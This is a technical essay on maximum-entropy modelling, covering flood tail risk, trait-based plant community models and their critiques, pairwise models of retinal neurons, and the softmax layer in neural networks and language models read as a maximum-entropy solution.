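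The choice has large consequences. Let $x$ be the size of a flood relative to the smallest one on record, so that $x\ge1$, and suppose floods have an average size of 2. With a uniform reference measure, constraining that average gives

$$p(x)=e^{-(x-1)},\qquad P(x>10)=e^{-9}\approx0.00012.$$

Constraining the average of $\ln x$ to 0.5 instead gives a power law:

$$p(x)=2x^{-3},\qquad P(x>10)=10^{-2}=0.01.$$

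This distribution also has an average of 2, so you can't distinguish the two models by average flood size. But a flood more than ten times the smallest has a 1 in 8,000 chance under the first model and a 1 in 100 chance under the second.

Frank and Smith think that many natural scales are linear for small values and logarithmic for large ones. For the floods, the corresponding statistic is $\ln(1+b(x-1))$, where $b$ determines where the scale changes over. Keeping the average at 2 then gives

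$$P(x>10)=(1+9b)^{-(1+1/b)}.$$

The probability of a disaster is 0.0009 for $b=0.1$, 0.006 for $b=0.5$ and 0.01 for $b=1$, and it approaches 0.00012 as $b$ shrinks to zero. Because the probability depends so heavily on it, the modeller needs to know the size above which floods should be compared by their ratios rather than their differences.

Frank's explanation of these patterns has changed over time. *The common patterns of nature* (2009) relied on maximum entropy, on the ground that observed patterns combine many small processes whose fluctuations tend to cancel. Frank (2016), in *Common probability patterns arise from simple invariances*, dispenses with entropy altogether. He assumes that there is a scale $T(x)$ on which a shift changes the probabilities only by a constant factor, $f(T+a)=\alpha_a f(T)$. For a very small shift this becomes $f'(T)=-\lambda f(T)$, and the solution is

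$$p(x)\;\propto\;e^{-\lambda T(x)}.$$

Stretching $T$ makes no difference either, because $\lambda$ shrinks to compensate. This argument neatly derives the exponential form, but we still have to choose the statistic when we choose $T$.

Independence of units does not settle that choice. Changing the unit multiplies every $x$ by a constant $a$. If this may only shift $T$, then $T$ must be proportional to $\ln x$, plus a constant. But Frank also lets the change stretch $T$, which allows $T=x$, since $ax$ is a stretched version of $x$. His appendix covers this case with a family of scales $e^{\beta w}$, where shifting $w$ makes no difference. With $w=\ln x$, the scale is $x^\beta$. Setting $\beta=1$ gives the ordinary average, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the model approaches the one that constrains the average of $\ln x$, so both flood models belong to the same symmetric family.

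A modeller who accepts a logarithmic scale must still choose which averages to constrain on it. Constraining the averages of both $\ln x$ and $(\ln x)^2$ gives a truncated log-normal distribution, in which very large floods are usually rarer than under a power law.

The more serious danger is circular reasoning, in which the statistic is derived from the form of the distribution it is supposed to explain. This is always possible for a positive density $p$, because it is exponential in $T=-\log p$. Frank and Smith say that one can deduce the scale from the form of a known distribution. In Frank's treatment of the gamma distribution, for example, the scale is $x-\alpha\ln x$, where $\alpha$ is a parameter of the gamma distribution itself. Constraining $x$ and $\ln x$ separately would keep $\alpha$ out of the statistic, but the modeller would still have to choose those two quantities.

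Frank says the invariances behind a scale may come from observation or assumption. He concedes that invariance is often "tautologically related to supposedly more concrete assumptions", such as conservation of energy, and that justifying it remains an open problem. In *A simple derivation and classification of common probability distributions* (2010), Frank and Smith expected their choice of fundamental principles to be controversial.

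A symmetry has consequences that an analyst can check, so it can still be more than a redescription. Under the power law, a quarter of the floods above any size $u$ also exceed $2u$, while under the exponential model, 37% of the floods above any size $u$ also exceed $u+1$. A hydrologist with a long record of floods of sizes 1 to 5 could test both statements before anyone had seen a flood of size 10. If the first held throughout that range and the second failed, that would be evidence for constraining the average of $\ln x$, although the hydrologist would still be assuming that the first held for larger floods.

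## Testing whether the constraints carry the prediction

A maximum-entropy model can fit well because maximising entropy was a good way to choose among the distributions that satisfy the constraints. It can also fit well because those distributions are all nearly alike, or because the analyst calculated the constraints from the same numbers the model then predicts. A few calculations beyond the fit itself can distinguish these cases.

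The first test is to work out how much freedom the constraints leave. A die that averages 4.5 spots may show a six in between 0% and 70% of its tosses. If the average is 5.8, the range shrinks to between 80% and 96%, because each toss that isn't a six falls short of six by one to five spots. An analyst who chose the distribution with the lowest entropy would predict the share of sixes badly in the first case but lose little accuracy in the second.

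| Average spots | Permitted probability of a six | At highest entropy | At lowest entropy | Squared correlation between the two distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 0 to 0.70 | 0.347 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 5.8 | 0.80 to 0.96 | 0.833 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

When the average is 5.8, a close match between the model and the record is no evidence for maximising entropy, because minimising it would have matched almost as well. Ecologists argued over a similar case.

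### Plants in abandoned vineyards

Shipley, Vile and Garnier (2006), in *From Plant Traits to Plant Communities*, wanted to predict which species dominate a plot of land without modelling how every species competes with every other. They treated the living matter on a site as a huge number of captured resource units, shared out among the species. If all species were equivalent, the counting argument would favour equal shares. But an environment favours some traits over others (an old field may suit perennials, for instance), and this shows up in the average traits of the vegetation. They used those averages as constraints:

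$$\bar t_j=\sum_i p_i\,t_{ij},\qquad p_i\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\sum_j\lambda_j t_{ij}\Big).$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of the biomass that belongs to species $i$, and $t_{ij}$ is that species' value for trait $j$.

The data came from 12 vineyards in southern France that farmers had abandoned 2 to 42 years earlier. Thirty herbaceous species made up at least 80% of the biomass. The eight traits were whether the plant was annual or perennial, its number of seeds, the date its seeds matured, its leaf area per unit of mass, its height, and the masses of its leaves, stem and whole above-ground body before reproduction. With the averages of these eight traits as constraints, the model accounted for 94% of the variation in the species' abundances across the sites.

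The prediction is circular in its use of data, because calculating $\bar t_j$ in the first equation requires the abundances $p_i$ that the model is meant to predict. At each site, the analyst condenses 29 free abundances into eight averages, and the model turns those averages back into abundances.

Shipley and his co-authors also tried replacing the measured averages with smoothed values. They fitted a smooth curve to each trait's averages as a function of the site's age and took the constraint values from the curves. The predicted abundances had a correlation of 0.96 with smoothed versions of the observed ones. But they had fitted the curves to data from the same 12 sites, so this did not test the model on new sites.

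### How much the averages gave away

*Science* published two critical comments titled *Comment on "From plant traits to plant communities"*. In one, Roxburgh and Mokany (2007) showed that the method can have high explanatory power even when a computer generates all the traits and abundances randomly and independently.

Part of the reason also applies in regression, where eight irrelevant predictors will explain, on average, $8/29$, or 28%, of the variance among 30 observations. *Response to Comments on "From Plant Traits to Plant Communities"* concedes this but denies any circularity or structural bias beyond the sampling bias of the $r^2$ statistic.

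Because abundances cannot be negative, a single average can be far more informative than one predictor in an ordinary regression, which allows negative predictions. If a site has no perennials, its average for that trait is exactly zero, and the constraint excludes every perennial species at once.

In the other comment, Marks and Muller-Landau argued that entropy maximisation mattered relatively little and that the accuracy was largely a statistical effect. The original authors replied that the axioms of information theory justify maximising entropy instead of minimising it. That may be so, but it doesn't answer the objection, because for the die that averages 5.8, the minimum-entropy distribution would have fitted nearly as well as the maximum-entropy one that the axioms favour.

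Haegeman and Leoreau (2008), in *Limitations of entropy maximization in ecology*, reanalysed the vineyard data and concluded that the good results were "entirely due to the restrictive constraints". Their follow-up, *Trivial and non-trivial applications of entropy maximization in ecology* (2009), reports that in a third of the communities, only one set of abundances satisfies the constraints. Maximising entropy is then unnecessary, because one could solve the equations for the abundances directly. Shipley had replied that a small set of possibilities just means the constraints contain a lot of information. That is true, but the information came from the abundances themselves.

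When constraints are this tight, the data also cannot test the model's other assumptions well. Haegeman and Loreau reformulated the problem so that a state lists how many individuals each species has, which gives about $1.7\times10^{56}$ states for 1,000 individuals and 30 species. A reference measure proportional to $\prod_i 1/N_i!$, where $N_i$ is the number of individuals of species $i$, reproduces Shipley's predicted abundances. It also implies that each species' count follows a Poisson distribution, which they call unrealistic for ecology. A measure proportional to $\prod_i 1/(N_i+c)$, with $c$ a constant, predicts different abundances and a distribution with much better empirical support. The vineyard data cannot distinguish between the two measures because the constraints leave so little room for their predictions to differ.

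Haegeman and Loreau accepted some uses of the method in ecology. They praised work by Harte and colleagues, who constrained little more than a community's total area and its numbers of individuals and species. From these few inputs, the model made many predictions that could have been wrong, including how abundance varies among species and how the number of species grows with area.

### Shuffling the traits

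Shipley proposed permutation tests for such models in 2010, and R Documentation's *Inferential Permutation Tests for Maximum Entropy Models* describes software that carries them out. The software measures fit by

$$1-\frac{\sum_i(o_i-p_i)^2}{\sum_i(o_i-q_i)^2},$$

where $o_i$ is the observed abundance, $p_i$ the model's prediction and $q_i$ the reference measure. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and a value near zero means that the constraints add nothing to the reference measure. If $q$ contains each species' abundance in the surrounding region, for example, a fit near zero suggests that the traits add nothing to what the region's supply of seeds already explains. Ecologists still use the model for this kind of comparison. Gerkema and colleagues (2025) describe it as a way to separate the effects of trait selection, dispersal and chance.

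To test whether a fit is better than chance, the analyst shuffles the trait values among the species, recalculates the averages from the observed abundances and refits the model. Repeating this many times shows how well the model fits with arbitrary traits. A second version shuffles only some of the traits, such as height and leaf nitrogen, to test whether they improve the fit once the others are in the model.

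The shuffled models use the observed abundances in the same way as the real one, so they benefit equally from the leak. The comparison is therefore a fair test of whether any eight traits would have fitted as well, but it doesn't remove the leak. If the real traits fit better than the shuffled ones, this shows that abundance is related to these traits at these sites, but not that anyone could have predicted the abundances without measuring them first.

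Suppose a loaded die shows a six half the time and the other five faces equally often. Constraining the average number of spots gives a fit of 0.63. The test then shuffles the numbers among the faces. The fit depends only on which number lands on the loaded face, and a 1 works exactly as well as a 6. A third of all shuffles therefore fit as well as the real numbering, so the test gives no evidence that the number of spots matters.

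A permutation test gives a misleadingly low p-value to a statistic copied from the observed frequencies. Suppose an analyst modelling Wolf's white die, whose six faces all had different frequencies, constrains the average of the logarithm of those frequencies. The fit is perfect, and none of the other 719 arrangements of the logarithms fits as well, so the p-value is $1/720$, or 0.0014. The test checks whether the statistic is related to the frequencies, and a copy of the frequencies is as closely related to them as possible.

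### Predicting plants from the environment

A stricter test takes the trait averages from a source other than the plants' abundances. In *Trait-based community assembly*, Laughlin, Shipley and colleagues (2010) tried this with 79 understory species in 96 quadrats across 120 square kilometres of ponderosa pine forest. The model predicted abundances accurately when it used the observed averages, according to a description of the data, *A strong test of a maximum entropy model of trait-based community assembly*. When it used only environmental variables, the median correlation between cross-validated predictions and observed abundances was 0.560.

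A correlation of 0.560 is a success that would interest someone who wanted to know what will grow on an unsurveyed site, but it is more modest than the vineyard results suggested. Squaring it gives about 31% of the variation, compared with 94% in the original paper. The two figures come from different places and different numbers of species, so the gap between them does not measure the leak exactly.

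### Pairs of neurons in the retina

Neuroscientists faced a related question with no leak as obvious as the one in the vineyards. In 2006 Schneidman and colleagues analysed recordings of 40 cells from a salamander's retina, divided into about 150,000 windows of 20 milliseconds. In each window a cell either fired or stayed silent. For small groups of up to ten cells, they constrained how often each cell fired and how often each pair fired together, and reported that the resulting model captured most of the correlation structure. The usual measure is

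$$\frac{H_{\text{ind}}-H_{\text{pair}}}{H_{\text{ind}}-H_{\text{true}}},$$

where $H_{\text{ind}}$ is the entropy of a model with independent cells, $H_{\text{pair}}$ that of the pairwise model and $H_{\text{true}}$ that of the data. A value of 1 would mean that interactions among three or more cells add nothing.

Roudi, Nirenberg and Latham pointed out in 2009 that a pairwise model of a small, quiet group of cells will succeed almost regardless of how the cells interact. For ten cells, the model constrains only 55 averages and there are 1,024 possible patterns, but the small number of constraints is less reassuring than it looks because most of those patterns hardly ever occur.

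Suppose each of $N$ cells fires in one window with probability $\delta$. There are about $N^2/2$ pairs of cells and $N^3/6$ triples. If interactions change the frequency of coincidences by moderate factors, the independent model gets the pairs wrong, with a total error on the order of $N^2\delta^2$. The pairwise model gets the pairs right and errs only from the triples onwards, with a total error on the order of $N^3\delta^3$. The ratio of these errors is the share of the structure that the pairwise model misses, and it is roughly proportional to $N\delta$ as long as $N\delta$ is small.

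In the retina $\delta$ is about 0.02, so $N\delta$ is 0.2 for ten cells. If the cells were independent, two or more would fire together in 1.6% of windows, and only one in twenty of those windows would involve three or more. With 100 independent cells, more than half of the windows in which two or more fire together would involve three or more.

If cells fire often, even a group of three could show that a pairwise model fails. Suppose each cell fires in half the windows, and the third fires exactly when one of the other two does but not both. Every pair is then independent, so the pairwise model treats all three cells as independent and has an entropy of 3 bits. The true entropy is 2 bits, and the model captures none of the structure.

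Roudi and colleagues' argument is that a pairwise model's success with ten quiet cells is poor evidence that pairwise models will work for large populations. It does not imply that they fail, and later studies found that they described much larger groups of retinal cells well. Even when a pairwise model fits well, the interactions themselves may not be pairwise, since Merchan and Nemenman found in simulations that such models can describe strongly interacting systems with interactions of any order.

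### Maximum entropy against a random choice

Many distributions share the same firing rates and pair correlations. In *Random versus maximum entropy models of neural population activity*, Ferrari, Obuchi and Mora (2016) used the same retinal recordings to ask whether the distribution with the highest entropy is better than the rest.

They sampled distributions $P$ that met the constraints, with a density proportional to $e^{\Gamma H(P)}$. At $\Gamma=0$ every permitted distribution is equally likely, and as $\Gamma$ grows the samples concentrate around the maximum-entropy one. Van Enk's dice problem led to a prior of the same form. The sampling is laborious because the permitted distributions for eight cells already fill a space of 219 dimensions, so they did not go beyond eight cells. At that size the recording was still long enough to estimate the true distribution directly.

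For a typical group of seven cells, only a negligible fraction of the random distributions came as close to the data as the maximum-entropy distribution did. Averaging all the random distributions gave a closer match, but maximum entropy was usually closer still. Its advantage grew with the size of the group. The average was closer in a sizeable minority of the smaller groups, but maximum entropy was closer in all 200 groups of eight tested.

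The groups where maximum entropy did worse tended to have strong correlations. Three cells can show the problem, because once their firing rates and pair correlations are fixed, the only free number is how often all three fire together. The example below uses 150,000 windows, with each cell firing in 2% of them.

| Covariance of each pair | Permitted number of triple firings | Average of the random distributions | Maximum entropy |
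|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0 to 90 | 45 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 120 to 1,560 | 840 | about 1,310 |

The first row has the median covariance in the retina. Random distributions fall in the middle of the permitted range and predict far too many triple firings for weakly correlated cells. When correlations are strong, the maximum-entropy prediction moves towards the top of the range. Ferrari and colleagues found that it then tends to overestimate the number of triple firings.

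The value of outperforming a random distribution depends on how that distribution is chosen, and this one is unusual. If only the firing rates of two cells are constrained, to 2% each, the cells may fire together anywhere from 0 to 2% of the time. A uniform choice among the permitted distributions averages 1%, which is 25 times what independence predicts. The comparison therefore shows that retinal cells behave more like the maximum-entropy model than like cells with a strong tendency to fire together. Another way of spreading probability over the permitted distributions would give a different baseline.

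Maximum entropy may also need well-chosen statistics to be more accurate than a random choice. Ferrari and colleagues recount earlier calculations on artificial problems in which it was no more accurate when the constrained statistics were completely random, but was more accurate when they varied smoothly from one state to similar ones. Firing rates and pair correlations vary smoothly in this way, because changing the state of one cell changes only a few of them.

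### Larger populations

Nobody can estimate the true distribution for more than a thousand cells, so Lynn and colleagues tested their tree of correlations among 1,485 mouse neurons in other ways. In one test, they replaced the chosen correlations with the same number of random ones. The random trees' predictions for how many neurons are active at once were almost indistinguishable from those for independent neurons, but the chosen tree correctly predicted some moments of mass activity that are over 100 times more common than they would be if the neurons were independent.

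The other test concerned pairs outside the tree. The model reproduced the distribution of mutual information among roughly the 1,500 most informative pairs to within experimental error, although many of those pairs were not in the tree. Random trees and trees that joined physical neighbours did this much less accurately.

A comparison with random constraints can mislead when the analyst has searched the data for the best ones, because even in pure noise the best of a million pairs will score higher than a random pair. This bias appears small here. If all 1,485 neurons and the roughly 70,000 video frames were independent, the highest estimate of shared information among the 1.1 million pairs would be about 0.00025 bits. The connections in the chosen tree average 0.018 bits, some 70 times as much. Successive frames are not independent, so the real noise level is higher, but Lynn and colleagues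 corrected their estimates for the limited amount of data. With a shorter recording, it would be safer to choose the tree from one part and score it on another.

### A procedure for testing a fitted model

An analyst can start, as with the die, by calculating the range of values that the constraints allow for each predicted quantity. For averages and probabilities, this is a standard linear-programming problem. If the range is narrow, the constraints determine the answer, and the analyst only has to ask where their values came from. The tests below detect different faults.

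| Test | What it can detect | How a faulty argument can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Predict statistics that were not constrained | Circularity by data, if the model only returns the averages it received | The constraints already force the held-out statistics |
| Compare with the same number of randomly chosen constraints | Circularity by form, if any list of that length would fit | The analyst searched the same data for the best constraints |
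| Permute the constraint values, or the statistics behind them | Circularity by form, if the fit survives the shuffling | The analyst copied the statistic from the record |
| Estimate the constraint values on separate data | Circularity by data | The separate data are near-duplicates of the first |

One permutation test shuffles traits among species to check whether these particular traits matter. Another gives each vineyard a different vineyard's averages to check whether the values matter. If the predictions are almost as accurate with the swapped averages, their success came from whatever all the vineyards have in common.

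The vineyard study could have used separate data in two ways. It sampled four small plots at each site, so it could have taken the averages from two plots and predicted the abundances in the other two. That test would be easy to pass, though, because neighbouring plots resemble each other. A harder test, and one closer to what an ecologist wants to know, would be to leave out a whole vineyard and predict its averages from its age, using curves fitted to the other eleven.

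None of the tests in the table reliably detects the logarithm-of-frequencies trick if the second record comes from the same source as the first. Frequencies from the first 10,000 throws of Wolf's die will predict the next 10,000 very well. To detect the trick, the analyst has to keep the statistic fixed and test it on a different die or vineyard, letting only the multiplier change.

These tests cannot detect circularity by concept. Suppose an experienced botanist scores each species for how well it "belongs" in old fields, and an ecologist uses the score as a trait. The score will predict better than random or shuffled scores, help predict statistics that were not constrained, and work in vineyards the botanist has never visited, with averages estimated from the vineyards' age alone. The ecologist would have a useful forecast but no explanation of why some species take over old fields, because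 the botanist's score already reflected which species do well there.

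## The softmax output layer as a maximum-entropy model

Most neural networks that sort inputs into classes end in a softmax layer, and so do the language models that predict the next word of a text. The earlier layers turn an input $x$ into a list of numbers $h(x)$, the features. The softmax layer gives each class $k$ a score $w_k\cdot h(x)$, a weighted sum of the features, and turns the scores into probabilities:

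$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(w_k\cdot h(x)\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big(w_j\cdot h(x)\big)}.$$

Training normally chooses the weights that minimise cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ for the correct class. For fixed features, the layer with these weights is also the solution to a maximum-entropy problem.

### Softmax weights are Lagrange multipliers

Suppose there are $N$ training examples, each with an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$. The model only has to predict labels, not how often each input occurs. The quantity to maximise is therefore the conditional entropy of the label, averaged over the training inputs:

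$$H=-\frac1N\sum_i\sum_k p(k\mid x_i)\log p(k\mid x_i).$$

There is one set of constraints for each class $k$. The features of the examples labelled $k$ must add up to the total that the model expects:

$$\frac1N\sum_i p(k\mid x_i)\,h(x_i)=\frac1N\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}h(x_i).$$

If one feature is the constant 1 (the bias, in a network), its constraint makes the expected number of examples in each class equal the actual number. The other constraints then match the average of each feature over the examples labelled $k$.

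Now attach a vector of multipliers $w_k$ to the constraints for class $k$, and one more multiplier to the normalisation of each input's probabilities. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(k\mid x_i)$ to zero gives

$$\log p(k\mid x_i)=w_k\cdot h(x_i)+\text{a term that is the same for every class}.$$

Normalising over the classes produces the softmax formula, so the layer's weights are the Lagrange multipliers.

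*A Maximum Entropy Approach to Natural Language Processing* (Berger, Della Pietra and Della Pietra, 1996) brought this conditional version of the method to language processing. Its first example is a translator who always renders the English word "in" as one of five French phrases. If all we know is that the translator picks *dans* or *à* half the time, maximum entropy gives those two 1/4 each and the other three 1/6 each. To use the context, the paper defines features of the input and output together. For example, a feature might be 1 when the translation is *en* and the next English word is a month, and 0 otherwise. A softmax layer uses the same kind of statistic, an indicator for the class multiplied by one of the numbers in $h(x)$.

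### Minimising cross-entropy is the dual problem

Substituting the softmax formula back into the Lagrangian cancels the terms that contain the model's probabilities. With $Z(x_i)$ as the softmax denominator, what remains is

$$\frac1N\sum_i\Big(\log Z(x_i)-w_{y_i}\cdot h(x_i)\Big)=-\frac1N\sum_i\log p(y_i\mid x_i),$$

which is the cross-entropy. Whatever the weights, it is at least as large as the conditional entropy of any model that meets the constraints, and the two are equal at the solution. Minimising cross-entropy over the weights is therefore the dual of maximising entropy over the probabilities. Berger and colleagues state the same result in terms of likelihood.

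At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $w_k$ is zero:

$$\frac1N\sum_i\Big(\mathbf 1[y_i=k]-p(k\mid x_i)\Big)\,h(x_i)=0.$$

The bracket is the label indicator, 1 or 0, minus the predicted probability. This condition is the constraint rearranged. For example, suppose one feature in a spam filter is the number of exclamation marks in an email. After training, the total number of exclamation marks in the emails labelled spam equals the total over all training emails when each email's count is multiplied by its predicted probability of being spam. The filter may still be wrong about emails with exactly three exclamation marks, or about next month's emails.

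Sometimes no finite weights satisfy the condition. If every email with an exclamation mark is spam, a larger weight on the exclamation mark always fits the training data better, just as a die that must average six spots needs an infinite multiplier. Berger and colleagues note that in such cases the maximum-entropy model is a limit of softmax models.

### Weight decay loosens the constraints

In practice, training usually includes weight decay, which keeps the weights small. In its simplest form, it adds the penalty $\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_k\lVert w_k\rVert^2$ to the cross-entropy. The condition at the minimum becomes

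$$\frac1N\sum_i\Big(\mathbf 1[y_i=k]-p(k\mid x_i)\Big)\,h(x_i)=\alpha\,w_k.$$

The model no longer matches the averages exactly. Each one misses by $\alpha$ times the corresponding weight, so the model misses by most on the statistics it relies on most heavily. The corresponding maximum-entropy problem drops the exact constraints and maximises

$$H-\frac{1}{2\alpha}\sum_k\lVert g_k\rVert^2,$$

where $g_k$ is the gap between the observed and expected averages for class $k$. Unlike the L1 penalty, weight decay shrinks the multipliers but rarely sets any of them to exactly zero.

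Weight decay also keeps the weights finite when they would otherwise grow without bound. If the penalty excludes the bias, as it does in many programs, the predicted class frequencies still match the observed ones exactly. With the adaptive optimisers common in language-model training, the multiple $\alpha$ can differ from weight to weight.

### Colour or shape

Suppose a network must learn to label eight items A or B. Three of the four red items are labelled A, and three of the four blue items are labelled B. Each item is also either a square or a circle, and each shape has two As and two Bs.

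If the features record colour, the constraints set the model's expected number of As to three among the red items and one among the blue. The model therefore gives a red item a 3/4 probability of being A and a blue item 1/4. On red items, the score for A exceeds the score for B by $\log 3\approx1.099$. The conditional entropy is 0.811 bits. If the features record shape, the model gives every item a 1/2 probability of being A, and the conditional entropy is 1 bit.

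Both models are maximum-entropy solutions that match their own constraints exactly, so the principle gives no reason to prefer colour. An analyst who misread the principle as advice to choose the features with the highest entropy would pick shape, which is useless here. Berger and colleagues write that maximum entropy "merely provides a recipe for combining constraints into a model", and they select features by a separate procedure.

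The same two attributes also allow other features. Suppose both red squares are A, both blue squares are B, and the circles of each colour include one A and one B.

| Features | Conditional entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| Shape | 1 |
| Colour | 0.811 |
| Colour and shape, as separate features | 0.811 |
| One feature for each combination of colour and shape | 0.5 |
| One feature for each item | 0 |

Adding shape to colour as a separate feature changes nothing, because the colour model's expected number of As among the squares is already two. A feature for each combination helps, because the label depends entirely on colour for squares and not at all for circles. The model in the last row has the lowest entropy, but it has only memorised eight labels and can't predict the label of a ninth object.

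Weight decay pulls the colour model's probabilities towards 1/2. The probability that a red item is A is 0.740 with $\alpha=0.01$, 0.676 with $\alpha=0.1$ and 0.550 with $\alpha=1$. The effect depends on how the features code colour. If they use 10 instead of 1 to mark an item's colour, the weights can be much smaller, and the probability with $\alpha=0.1$ is 0.749. A network that learns its features can therefore reduce the effect of weight decay on the last layer by making the features larger.

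### What the equivalence explains

The derivation explains the form of the readout, which turns features into probabilities. For a given set of features and constraints, the probabilities that maximize Shannon's entropy must be proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of the features.

A different entropy gives a different readout. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) obtains softmax by choosing the probabilities that maximise the average score plus a multiple of Shannon's entropy. Replacing Shannon's entropy with $\frac12\big(1-\sum_kp_k^2\big)$, half the entropy that belongs to the Brier score, and setting the multiple to 1 gives a readout known as sparsemax:

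$$p_k=\max(s_k-\tau,\,0),$$

where $s_k$ is the score of class $k$ and $\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For scores of 1, 0.5 and −1, softmax gives 0.574, 0.348 and 0.078, while sparsemax gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Sparsemax can rule a class out completely, which softmax cannot do with finite scores.

The derivation starts with $h(x)$ already fixed, so it doesn't explain the features. A softmax layer at the end of a network also doesn't show that the network has found good ones. Any classifier that gives every class a positive probability can be written as a softmax layer, with $h(x)$ as the list of its log-probabilities and each $w_k$ picking out one of them. This is the $\log p$ construction again, and it needs as many features as classes (or one fewer, since the probabilities add up to 1). With fewer features than that, the softmax form does restrict the model.

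### Hidden states and unembedding vectors

Language models have far fewer features than classes. Their classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their input is the text so far, called the context. The network turns a context $c$ into a final hidden state $h_c$, a list of $D$ numbers. The unembedding matrix $W$ has one row $w_v$ for each of the $V$ tokens in the vocabulary, and the score of token $v$ is $w_v\cdot h_c$.

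In maximum-entropy terms, the hidden state holds the features and the unembedding matrix holds the multipliers. For each token, the constraints require the model to match the average hidden state at the positions where that token comes next. A model with a vocabulary of 49,152 and a width $D$ of 4,096 has about 201 million constraints. It meets them only approximately, since training includes weight decay and usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum.

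The same formula can also be read as a maximum-entropy model of a single context. The possible states are the tokens, each column of $W$ is a statistic that assigns a number to every token, and the hidden state supplies the multipliers. Every context uses the same $D$ statistics but has its own multipliers. If the network could choose each hidden state freely, minimising cross-entropy would also make the average of the vectors $w_v$ in each context the same under the model as under the observed next tokens.

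### The softmax bottleneck

The second reading shows how width limits a language model. If the width is 1 and three tokens have the vectors 1, 2 and 3, the model can produce only the maximum-entropy distributions for a three-sided die with a fixed average number of spots. The middle token's probability can't exceed 1/3 in any context.

A width of 2 removes that limit but leaves others. Suppose the tokens *spring*, *summer*, *autumn* and *winter* sit in that order at the corners of a square centred on zero. The vectors for *spring* and *autumn* add up to zero, as do those for *summer* and *winter*, and so

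$$p(\text{spring})\,p(\text{autumn})=p(\text{summer})\,p(\text{winter}).$$

After "The equinox falls in", a good model would give *spring* and *autumn* probabilities of about 1/2 each, but this model can't give them equal probabilities above 1/4. Swapping the tokens between corners gives another pair the same problem. No arrangement of four tokens in a plane avoids it, but a width of 3 is enough to do so.

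Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, stated the general limit. Put the true log-probabilities in a matrix $A$ with one row for each context and one column for each token. A softmax model's version of this matrix has entries

$$\log p(v\mid c)=w_v\cdot h_c-\log Z_c.$$

The first term gives a matrix of rank at most $D$, so every row is a linear combination of the same $D$ rows. The second term adds the same number to every entry in a row, which can raise the rank by 1. If the rank of $A$ is greater than $D+1$, the model must give the wrong distribution for at least one context, however powerful the rest of the network is.

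Yang and colleagues hypothesised that natural language has a very high rank, because the next word depends subtly on context. For example, "North" often precedes "Korea" in an article on international politics but rarely in a textbook on American history. Models at the time had widths in the hundreds, while the rank could be as high as the number of tokens, around 100,000. They admitted that the hypothesis was hard to prove, because nobody knows the true distribution.

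To fix this, they averaged several softmax distributions. In the seasons example, one distribution could concentrate on *spring* and another on *autumn*, and their average would give each about 1/2. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, averaging lowered the test perplexity (the exponential of the average cross-entropy) from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. This reduced the cross-entropy by about 0.05 nats per word. An average of exponential distributions generally isn't exponential in the same statistics, so the new model no longer has the maximum-entropy form of a single softmax layer.

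### How much the bottleneck matters now

Most language models still use a single softmax layer, though a much wider one, so the rank limit remains. According to *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025), this limit even reveals information about models that outsiders can query only through an interface. Someone who collects enough vectors of scores could work out the model's width from their rank.

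Recent work suggests that the limit matters less than Yang and colleagues feared, at least for the most likely tokens. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that a width of 2 is enough to give the most likely token in every context its correct probability to any precision. This is possible because the tokens can be placed around a circle, where a hidden state that points at a token gives it the highest score. Lengthening the hidden state raises that token's probability continuously from $1/V$ towards 1, so it passes through the correct value. The probabilities of the other tokens may be badly wrong. Basri and Jacobs (2026) extend the idea to the top $m$ tokens in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, and show that even a random unembedding matrix can give these tokens their correct probabilities for rather large $m$.

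*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (Izzo, 2026) tested the high-rank hypothesis on real text. Izzo took about 84,000 contexts from the training data of the Pythia language models and counted which tokens followed each one. He then fitted a softmax layer of width 2,560 to these distributions, choosing the best hidden state for each context separately. This layer fit the distributions far more closely than any trained Pythia model did, including the largest, which has 12 billion parameters. Width therefore did not limit the models' fit on these contexts. Izzo cautions that the low-rank structure might not persist in a larger sample, since the models made about 300 billion predictions during training.

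Contexts with many plausible continuations are harder to represent. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, consider target distributions that give $k$ tokens equal probability and all others none. They prove that a width of $2k$ is enough to represent every such distribution if the network can produce ideal hidden states, though only as a limit, because softmax never gives a probability of exactly zero. A width of 4,096 would then be enough for any set of 2,048 equally likely tokens. With realistic hidden states, the required width is larger by a factor of about $\log(V/k)$.

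They also trained small language models on artificial text whose next-word distributions they knew exactly. Wider hidden states improved predictions considerably where many words could follow, but made almost no difference where only one could. Among published models, the predictions of OLMo-2 1B diverged more from those of the larger OLMo-2 13B in ambiguous contexts than in equally common unambiguous ones. Width may not explain all of this difference, since Zucchet and colleagues show that ambiguous distributions also take longer to learn and need more parameters to store.

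*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes the bottleneck as partly impeding expressivity in practice, and also cites a second problem that Godey and Artzi identified. In each context, the prediction errors form a list of $V$ numbers, the predicted probability of each token minus its observed frequency. Only $D$ weighted sums of these errors reach the rest of the network:

$$\sum_v\big(p(v\mid c)-\tilde p(v\mid c)\big)\,w_v,$$

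where $\tilde p$ is the observed frequency. This is the mismatch in the average of the vectors $w_v$. Errors that leave that average unchanged have no effect on how the network adjusts its features.

In several families of language models, Godey and Artzi found that the lost part of the error signal has 95–99% of the norm (the length) of the whole. This loss is less severe than it sounds, because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles and so their squared lengths add up. A signal that loses a part with 95% of its length still keeps one with 31%. The surviving part is also the exact gradient for the earlier layers. It is incomplete only compared with the signal in a model that could adjust every token's score separately.

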